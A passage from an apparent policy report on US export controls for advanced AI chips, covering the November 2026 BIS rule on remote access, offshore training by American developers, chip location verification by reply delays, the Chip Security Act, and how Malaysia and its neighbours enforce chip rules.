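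The condition could apply only to sales that need a license. More sales now need one because the November 2026 rule restricting remote access by Chinese companies also added license requirements for chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. However, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sales in those five countries to qualifying companies with U.S. headquarters are exempt. The condition might therefore not apply to an American company's cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Chips delivered before the condition existed would also not be covered, unless their owner accepted it in return for new chips.

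BIS would also have to want the information. It wrote the January conditions to keep American computing power away from foreign militaries and blacklisted companies, and a San Francisco developer would pass every check they require. An operator in Abu Dhabi that copied the Shanghai company's procedures would look up the developer, find nothing against it and rent it the cluster.

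## Export controls: from shipping chips to renting them

U.S. export law applies to advanced AI chips wherever they are, so it can reach a cluster in Johor or Abu Dhabi that no American company owns. Until recently, it controlled who could receive the chips but not who could use them over a network. A company in Beijing that could not buy an Nvidia H100 could lawfully rent one in Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS restricted large rentals like this, but the restriction depends on where the customer's parent company is based, so a San Francisco developer can still rent the same chips.

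### How the law follows a chip

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country. For example, Nvidia might ship chips from California to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, which later sells them to another company in Johor. Each step may need a US license, although only the first involves anyone in the United States.

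Many Nvidia chips never enter the United States, because a Taiwanese company makes them. BIS controls these through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the regulations to goods made abroad with American technology or software. *United States Announces Export Controls*, an account of the first AI chip controls in 2022, explains that the rule covers so much because all high-end chips have some connection to the United States, wherever they are made. A chip designer in another country probably uses American design software, for example, and its manufacturer uses American machines.

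Some license requirements apply to every shipment to a given country. Others depend on the recipient or the intended use, and can apply worldwide. The 2022 controls relied mainly on destination, so a Chinese company could have chips sent to a subsidiary in a country they did not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) addressed this by adding a headquarters test. From November 17, 2023, a seller needed a license to send advanced chips anywhere abroad if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, which consists of more than 20 countries under U.S. arms embargoes, including China. A seller therefore needed a license to ship H100s to Alibaba's own data center in Malaysia, but Alibaba could rent H100s from a Malaysian company without one.

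### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that left customers free to rent computing capacity. The opinion concluded that the regulations did not cover capacity supplied through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly concluded that a foreign user could remotely run software on American servers without an export taking place, provided the user could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

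The regulations control items, meaning goods, software and technical information. A customer who runs a program on someone else's machine does not receive any of these from the operator, so no export license was needed. This reasoning works well for items such as missile parts, where possession matters more than use, but poorly for AI training, because the developer wants the weights and can take them home while the chips stay in Johor. By 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the chips.

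### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to control the growth of computing power abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send advanced chips to any country. BIS would decide each application based on the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power, and the security measures the recipient accepted.

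Exceptions and special authorizations divided the world into rough tiers, with close allies at the top and arms-embargoed countries at the bottom. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of approved data center company. A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or certain allied countries, could get one authorization to build almost anywhere. A "national" validated end user could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but its authorization was narrower. Middle-tier countries also had limits on the total computing power they could receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its questions and answers about the rule that chips approved under an ordinary license would count toward the host country's allocation, while a national validated end user would have its own allocation.

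These limits would have affected offshoring by restricting the supply of clusters. If Malaysia reached its allocation, both American and Chinese developers would have found fewer chips to rent there.

The rule also controlled the export of unpublished weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations. This was the closest export law came to regulating offshoring by American developers. A San Francisco company that had passed 10^26 operations in Ohio would have needed a license or an exception to send a checkpoint to Abu Dhabi and continue training there. If it had started the run in Abu Dhabi, it would have had no such checkpoint to export.

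BIS wrote that U.S. developers "may need to build large clusters" abroad for the country to keep its lead in AI, so it was not trying to keep their training runs at home. It wanted those clusters to be in countries where theft and diversion were less likely, and it wanted to allow the weights of the best American models abroad only under strict security. It did not require developers to show that their training was safe.

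The government never enforced the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports. American companies and allied governments had protested the original rule.

The announcement left exporters unsure whether the 2023 headquarters test still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had moved that test into the worldwide license requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer enforcing. A year later, on May 31, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had never lapsed, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a license to receive the chips. But the guidance allowed genuine data center operators to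 keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice," and it did not restrict renting.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Meanwhile, Congress was considering whether to give BIS explicit power over chip rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, noted that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons backed a Senate version. The Senate had apparently not passed it by December 2026, and the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the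 session ends in early January.

The bill would give BIS no new power over the San Francisco developer, which is not a foreign person. The bill still matters to the legal argument about renting, because it suggests that many members of Congress thought BIS lacked the authority it would grant.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the Senate. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19 without the usual period for public comment beforehand. Johnson reported that the Commerce Department cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind export controls on commercial goods. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council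 wrote the rule. In Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen another agency write a BIS rule.

Under the main provision, a seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, in any country, that will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies covered by the 2023 headquarters test.

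BIS expects chip sellers and data centers to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership from China or another embargoed country. As in the proposed cloud rule, a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. This provision does not require Nvidia to get a license to sell to an operator that has no Chinese customers and no plans to find any.

However, if the operator later rents a large share of those chips to ByteDance, the operator or the chips' owner then needs a license. BIS can require this because a change in what an item is used for counts as an in-country transfer. The rule therefore regulates what the operator does with a controlled chip and does not have to treat renting as an export. Wiley Rein accordingly concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it.

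Building the chips into other equipment does not avoid the controls. A foreign product with only a small share of American parts is normally outside the regulations, but Morrison Foerster explains that sellers cannot use this exemption when they know the chips are going to a use the rule covers. A server assembled in Mexico or Taiwan is then treated the same as the chips inside it.

Operators have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get licenses for existing Chinese customers, and those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions." BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, about four weeks before the deadline. An operator in Johor may therefore have to decide whether to apply for a license or drop a customer before it knows whether BIS will revise the rule.

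The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The exemption covers a large part of ByteDance's business, but operators may struggle to apply it because a recommender can run on the same chips as a language model, and operators usually cannot see the data that a customer's model is trained on.

A separate provision requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS based it on an unusually high risk that buyers there will divert chips elsewhere. American buyers are exempt only if the supplier files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The rule also restores older license requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

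### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The rule defines "significant" computing power as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs just under 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s:

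12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and would need a little over ten years to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The table compares the threshold with two larger clusters, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s.

| Cluster | TPP | Multiple of the threshold | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 | 10.4 years |
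| About 3,100 B300s, roughly what Moonshot's canceled $150 million deal would have rented for a year | 122 million | 10 | 1 year |
| 100,000 H100s | 1.58 billion | 132 | 29 days |

The threshold is therefore far below frontier scale. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $16 million a year, which many ordinary companies could afford. A cluster of that size could still reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in just over a year. It could also run a finished model for many users, and BIS says it wants to limit running advanced models as well as training them.

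A low threshold also makes it harder to divide a large run among several operators. A Chinese developer would need about 7,900 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. If it rented 700 at each site to stay below the threshold, it would need 12 sites even with no loss of efficiency from dividing the work, and Rahman's simulations suggest that the loss would be considerable.

The rule partly addresses this by adding up the computing power at "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Three buildings that one operator runs as a single system would count together. It is much less clear whether 12 unrelated operators would count together because one customer used all their machines for the same run, and the operators might not know about one another. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider submitting comments on the threshold and the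 method of adding up sites.

Morrison Foerster also describes BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments as significant but contestable. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," under which a seller already needed a license for chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. A lot of money may depend on whether BIS is right. If the older rules covered chips that a Chinese company only rented, some suppliers broke the law before November 2026; otherwise, suppliers were right to rely on the 2009 opinion.

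Members of Congress who thought BIS was too slow have supported the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

### The San Francisco developer

A San Francisco developer could rent 100,000 H100s, 132 times the threshold, from a Malaysian company in Johor without triggering the remote-access control. The control depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. Renting through a new affiliate in Abu Dhabi would make no difference, because the affiliate's parent would still be American. If a Beijing company owned the San Francisco developer, the Malaysian operator would need a license for the same run.

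The five-country requirement is only a slightly bigger obstacle. The Malaysian operator now needs a license for new chips, which may slow construction of clusters the developer could rent. But if the developer bought chips for its own data center in Johor, it would qualify for the exemption for companies headquartered in the U.S.

The reports attached to that exemption could still be useful. They should show BIS that a large number of chips had gone to an American AI company in Malaysia, which the FRONTIER Act's registration form would not show. The reports would not reveal a rental, though, because the operator would already own the chips.

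The control on exporting model weights is also gone, because the November rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and removed the category that covered them. A developer can now start a run in Ohio, send a checkpoint to Abu Dhabi and finish the run there without needing a license under that control.

### How a license could carry safety conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make a chip license depend on how the buyer's customers train their models. It already imposes conditions for other purposes. In October 2024 it created a program that let approved foreign data centers receive chips without a license for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give detailed information about their customers and security, and that the host government would have to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. For sales of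 H200s to China, BIS requires third-party testing of the chips as well as the customer checks described earlier.

A condition of this kind would be most useful for site checks and stop orders. American authorities cannot carry these out themselves in Abu Dhabi, but the operator can open the building and switch off the machines.

| Possible condition on the operator | Closest precedent | What it would add |
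|---|---|---|
| Protect customers' weights to a set standard | Security terms in the 2024 program and the Diffusion Rule | A security duty on the company that controls the building |
| Report customers that train above 10^26 FLOP | Customer information in the 2024 program; lists of remote users for H200 sales | Notice of a run that the developer has not disclosed |
| Admit an independent assessor | Third-party testing of H200s, which covers the chips and not the models | A check that the developer's logs cover every machine |
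| Suspend a run when the U.S. government orders the developer to stop | None | A way to stop the run without the developer's cooperation |

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law and the Commerce Department licensed 100,000 new chips for the Abu Dhabi operator on these terms. The operator would ask the San Francisco developer for proof of federal registration before renting it the cluster. An assessor could visit during the run and compare the number of active machines with the developer's records. If the Secretary of Commerce ordered the run to stop and the developer ignored the order, the operator would have to cut off access or risk losing its license and future shipments.

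Like the reporting condition described earlier, these would apply only to sales that need a license. They would probably not cover CoreWeave's site in Norway or the Southgate cluster in Australia, because ordinary sales to close allies generally do not need a license now that the Diffusion Rule is gone.

An end-use control could apply everywhere, as the remote-access provision does. BIS could require a license whenever a seller or operator knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a developer that has not met its duties under a federal training-stage rule. The threshold could be much higher than 12 million TPP. A run that reaches 10^26 FLOP within a year at 40 percent utilization needs at least 7,900 H100s, or about 125 million TPP, so a threshold of 120 million TPP would still cover it. Most data center customers would be far below that threshold.

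The knowledge test would be manageable in this version, because the operator could ask each large customer for a signed statement that it had registered and was not subject to a stop order. A Malaysian operator would not have to judge whether a model was safe, and a San Francisco developer that lied would face penalties at home. The control could also cover chips already abroad, as the November rule does, by treating a new customer's training run as a change of use.

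The control would have to be based on a federal rule, because the Commerce Department has no evident reason to use chip licenses to enforce SB 53, especially while the administration opposes state regulation of AI.

### Objections

The Export Control Reform Act limits what BIS can do. Under a passage of the act BIS quoted in the Diffusion Rule, controls should focus on technologies that could "pose a serious national security threat to the United States." A condition on protecting weights from theft fits this easily. BIS could also defend a condition on dangerous models, because it argued in 2025 that advanced AI could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "even without malicious intent." A condition that the developer publish a safety framework would be harder to connect to national security.

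BIS would have a stronger case for imposing conditions on new chips than on chips already exported. Nobody doubts that it can refuse to license a shipment, so an operator that wants the chips has to accept its terms. For chips already in Abu Dhabi, BIS would have to argue that renting them to a new tenant counts as a transfer. An operator could respond that BIS told the industry for 17 years that the regulations didn't cover renting, and that the House thought a new statute was necessary.

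A president could add safety conditions quickly, but the next one could remove them just as quickly. BIS issued the November rule without first taking public comment, and it abandoned the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it. A developer planning a four-year lease would have reason to doubt that the conditions would last. A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would be harder to undo.

Allied governments might object as well. They disliked the Diffusion Rule partly because it limited their own access to chips. A safety condition on very large runs by American developers would intrude less, because a host country's companies could still buy as many chips as before. But it would still bring American assessors into foreign data centers and require local operators to carry out American orders. The November rule may already have reduced goodwill, because countries that tolerate evasion could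 face import restrictions and tighter chip controls under it.

Few buyers could switch to chips that carry no American conditions in the short term, which weakens the economic objection that the conditions will drive them away. By Garcia Herrero's figures, replacing 100,000 H100s would take roughly 220,000 to 400,000 leading Chinese chips, and China does not make enough for its own companies. BIS has also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks violating U.S. export controls, with penalties that can include prison. A San Francisco developer would be reckless to take that risk to avoid filing safety reports.

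A new chip designer abroad would also face difficulties. The November rule tightened the checks chip factories must make before shipping advanced chips for designers in countries subject to license requirements. If a company in the Gulf designed its own AI chip and had it made in Taiwan with American equipment, the foreign direct product rule could still apply to the chip.

The long-term risk is more serious. Every condition gives foreign buyers another reason to pay for alternatives, and the United States would lose this leverage altogether if they found them. This is a reason to use conditions sparingly. A condition that applied only to runs above 10^26 FLOP would affect a handful of customers, and an operator in Abu Dhabi might accept it readily if the other choice were a slower chip.

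## Chip location verification: what it can and cannot show

Location verification is a technical check of where a chip physically is, and Congress may soon require some form of it for exported AI chips. Without such a check, a chip license for a data center in Johor or Abu Dhabi does little to stop the operator from selling some of the chips to a buyer in China, or a reseller from diverting them before they arrive. Location verification is a promising tool against smuggling but a weak one against offshoring, because a San Francisco developer training a model abroad would rent chips that stay where the license puts them.

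### How a reply time limits distance

The main method uses a landmark server, a computer at a known place that the regulator or the chip maker trusts. Each advanced AI chip holds its own secret cryptographic key. The check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare a reply in advance.
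4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km of distance:

maximum distance = 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it must be within 500 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would take almost 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in mainland China or on Hainan. But the 500 km circle also includes Johor, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the reply time doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia.

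Real replies are slower than the formula's minimum because cables bend around coastlines, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. A chip 50 km away might therefore take 5 milliseconds to reply. These delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so the limit is loose but still valid. An honest operator with a poor connection may set off a false alarm.

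The 100 km figure assumes ordinary fiber. Radio signals travel about 50% faster, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 km per millisecond. The chip in the example would then be within 750 km of Singapore, still far from China. Estimating distance from typical internet speeds would be a mistake, because an unusually fast connection would make a distant chip look close.

Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be inside every server's circle. If the same chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur in 2 milliseconds, it is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore and the city of Johor Bahru but not the nearest coast of Sumatra. A slow reply to a server in Sumatra wouldn't rule out that coast, because the signal may have taken a detour. To do that, the regulator would need a fast reply to another server in Malaysia, far enough east that the Sumatran coast fell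 outside its circle.

How close the servers must be to the chip depends on which border matters. The Iranian mainland is only about 240 km from Abu Dhabi, so a server in Abu Dhabi would need to receive the chip's reply within 2.4 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building compliance checks into AI hardware, notes that location checks can be very precise when the server is very close to the chip.

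The check locates the key that signed the reply. If someone extracts the key from the chip or takes control of a landmark server, the result no longer shows where the chip is. Better physical protection for keys and a registry that ties each chip to one site would help. The check also works only on chips that are running and connected. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. A smuggled chip would probably stop replying, so the regulator needs a rule that makes a failure to reply a reason to investigate.

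### Other ways to find a chip

Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because AI chips have no receivers, the signals are weak inside a data center, and a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Satellites may be more useful for carrying the challenge and reply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that satellite links could supplement or replace the internet for this purpose, if they are secure and affordable.

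An operator can also report its own chips' locations, using shipping papers, inventories or data from its servers. This costs little and catches honest mistakes, but it is weak against a dishonest operator, which can forge the papers.

Inspectors can visit the site and read serial numbers. This works well but takes a lot of staff, and people have staged fake equipment for inspectors, so Avellar and Grunewald advise checking that the machines actually work. They also describe a cheaper method, the random return request. BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby U.S. embassy or consulate. If a tenth of a cluster's chips were missing, 30 requests would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent were missing, the same probability would take about 315 requests. A study they cite found that a computing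 center replaced about 0.45 percent of its Nvidia chips a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year anyway.

Avellar and Grunewald rated most of these methods. The ratings are the authors' own judgments and do not come from tests.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply delay | Novel | High | Covers only chips that are running and connected |
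| Export documents | Relatively established | Low | Owners can forge them |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Slow and costly |
| Video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Embassies need storage and trained staff |

The high rating for reply delay seems generous, given how little public testing the method has had. The method makes most sense as the first layer of a system, as the paper recommends, with a video call or a visit when a reply looks wrong.

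### Accuracy, cost and Nvidia's tool

There is little public evidence from working systems. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best (32 km, or a third of a millisecond of delay). That can place a chip in a metropolitan area but not in a particular building, and it may not distinguish Singapore from Johor, parts of which are less than 20 miles from central Singapore. A regulator who needed to know which of two neighboring operators had a chip would have to inspect the sites in person.

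Chip location verification would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop the chip's built-in software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run a network of landmark servers. There are roughly 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China, so the network would cost about $1 to $4 a year for each, or at most roughly the price of renting one for two hours.

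Nvidia has moved faster on chip location tracking than researchers expected. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put it two to four years away. By November 30, 2026, Nvidia's free tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia announced that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI chips would have to use it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool combines operating data from servers with communication delays. The software had previously been optional, and Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

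The location data are meant for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia has good reason to make the tool work, since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about smuggling. But it also earns money from the customers it would be checking, and because the requirement is private, Nvidia can drop it at any time. The announcement covers specialist cloud companies, so it may miss a telephone company or a conglomerate that buys chips for its own data center.

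### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would legally require chip location checks. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), Republican Bill Huizenga introduced it in the House in May 2025, with Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead, and Republican Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill unanimously on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that a smuggling indictment the week before had made the bill more urgent.

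The bill would let the Commerce Department choose on-site audits, delay checks or another method of verifying a chip's location. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also listed periodic certifications by American companies that keep control of their chips. Under that option, an American cloud company in Johor might only have to submit certifications, while an Emirati operator would face audits or delay checks.

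Rehman objects that the year is too long and that operators could prepare for "periodic" audits, since these need not be surprise visits. The second objection is stronger, but it matters less if the department chooses delay checks, which a server can run at any hour.

By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House approved its version in July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that Senate leaders planned that month to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate version. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include all three in the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,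 2026) reported that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that the text could appear within days.

None of this is law yet. An advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent. The wording could also change. An amendment that Huizenga (2026) submitted for the House defense bill in June would have started with a study of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. One of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, so Congress may address chip rentals through the defense bill even if the Remote Access Security Act lapses.

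Supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren told Huang that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds the commercial argument that if BIS could see where chips were, it could approve more exports and would not need broad restrictions that push buyers toward Chinese chips. The argument is plausible for countries that BIS distrusts only because of diversion, but it does not apply to buyers that BIS distrusts for other reasons.

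In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a chip industry group that includes Nvidia, described the tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its November announcement makes it hard to argue that a rough location check is infeasible.

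Nvidia has also said that it wants "no backdoors" and "no kill switches" in its chips. The Action Fund replies that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a company from adding one. The clause does mean that the bill would not give the U.S. government a way to switch off chips in Abu Dhabi if a developer ignored an order to stop training.

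China objects to the whole package of US chip curbs. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes an embassy spokesman who accused the United States of politicizing trade and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains, but did not address location checks in particular. A foreign buyer might worry more that the checks would expose its operations to Washington, but they need not reveal much. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a version in which the chip measures its own distance from a landmark and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

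### What the chips are computing

The San Francisco developer's rented chips in Abu Dhabi would pass every location check. A signed reply identifies the chip but not the customer using it, so the replies would be the same if the operator rented the chips to a hospital or left them idle.

A regulator could still use location data to identify where a large run is possible. Since a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year takes at least 7,900 H100s, a registry of chips by site would produce a fairly short list of data centers to ask about. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests a further test, a puzzle so large that only many chips working together in one place could solve it in time. Solving it could confirm that a cluster is still whole, but would not show what the cluster does between puzzles.

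Someone has to examine the operator's usage records to find out whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which the cloud company would calculate each customer's total FLOP with the run-time formula and check the result against its bills. They rate this method as novel and of medium effectiveness.

The proposal would need two changes to catch an offshore run. First, it would have to cover American customers. The paper's example is a limit on the computing power that a foreign cloud company may supply to non-American customers, which would leave out the San Francisco developer. Second, the regulator would need monthly figures, or a notice when a customer passed a set amount. Under the proposal, companies would report twice a year, and the 145-day run described earlier could start and finish between two reports.

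Usage records show how much a customer computed but not what the computation was for. A workload report would also classify the job. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while the load from answering users' queries rises and falls with demand, so power use and network traffic can help distinguish the two. These signals are less reliable when a customer mixes both kinds of work.

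Detailed proof about a training run would have to come from the developer. Researchers have proposed a training transcript, made up of saved checkpoints and a record of the data the model saw between them. A verifier would pick a few stretches at random, repeat the computation and check that it leads from one checkpoint to the next. Repeating 1 percent of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would take about 3.5 million H100-hours, or $7 million at $2 an hour. Secrecy is a bigger problem than cost, because the verifier would handle the developer's weights and training data. Small rounding differences between machines also complicate the comparison, and no developer has publicly shown the method working on a frontier run.

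Hardware might eventually verify more than a chip's location. The "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" would put a secure processor alongside each AI chip to enforce or report on agreed rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a strong version would make location checks unnecessary, since a government could rely on the chip's behavior wherever it was. But it expresses doubt that the H100's existing protection against reverting to older built-in software is secure enough. New chips could be needed, according to the paper, and clusters already running in Johor would not have them.

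| Question | Evidence | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Reply delays, backed by inspection | In early use |
| Who is renting them? | The operator's customer checks | Established among chip exporters; no U.S. duty on foreign clouds to report American customers |
| How much did the customer compute? | Usage records and bills | Data exist; audits are new |
| Was it training? | Power, network and utilization data | Probably workable; unproven against a customer that hides it |
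| Did the run follow the rules? | Training transcripts, secure processors | Research |

Even a perfect transcript covers only the run that the developer chose to disclose. To rule out a second run, an assessor has to account for the rest of the cluster's time. The 100,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi provide almost 350 million chip-hours over 145 days. If the operator's records left a fifth of those hours unexplained, the missing hours would be enough for another training run of 10^26 FLOP.

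## Southeast Asia: how host countries enforce chip and compute restrictions

Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia have had to decide how far to help enforce American restrictions on the Chinese developers that rent computing power in the region. So far, Malaysia and Singapore have relied on their own permit, customs and fraud laws, which apply when someone moves a chip or lies about it. These laws do not cover an operator that openly rents out chips that stay in its data center, which is all a San Francisco developer would need to train a model there.

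### Malaysia

Malaysia controls the export of AI chips but requires no permit to import them. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export or re-export high-performance American AI chips, or to ship them through the country. Giving customs false information about such goods is an offense under the Customs Act 1967. The ministry summarized these rules in a statement of November 13, 2026, which AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports.

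Malaysia requires no permit to import chips, so it does not check whether a buyer should have had an American license. Malaysian customs therefore had no permit rule for stopping chips shipped without one in the year after May 2025, when exporters were unsure whether the American headquarters test still applied. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a source in the chip supply chain who told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips moved through this gap. That figure is one person's estimate and isn't limited to Malaysia.

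Officials visit data centers for what the ministry describes as routine monitoring, but they can learn only a limited amount there. According to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, Malaysian regulations do not require data centers to disclose their end users. Nvidia goes further than the state by requiring its cloud partners to supply some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

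The Malaysian government's public position on Speedmatrix, the local arm of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, shifted within three days in November 2026. On November 10, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the company was not under investigation. On November 12, he said that if it had bought chips for its own use in data centers, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On November 13, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had sent any chips abroad. It also said that Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account.

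The United States announced its rule on remote access on November 16. Two days later, Johari told Reuters that operators should comply. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once Washington had clarified the requirements. Despite the "must" in that headline, Malaysian law does not require operators to comply, since a minister's statement does not create an offense.

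On November 24, the ministry said that Malaysia's investment agency would advise operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the United States had just blacklisted. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes the advice as a way to shield the industry from the American crackdown. The advice had no more legal force than the previous step, but operators may follow it to stay on good terms with the agency and their chip suppliers.

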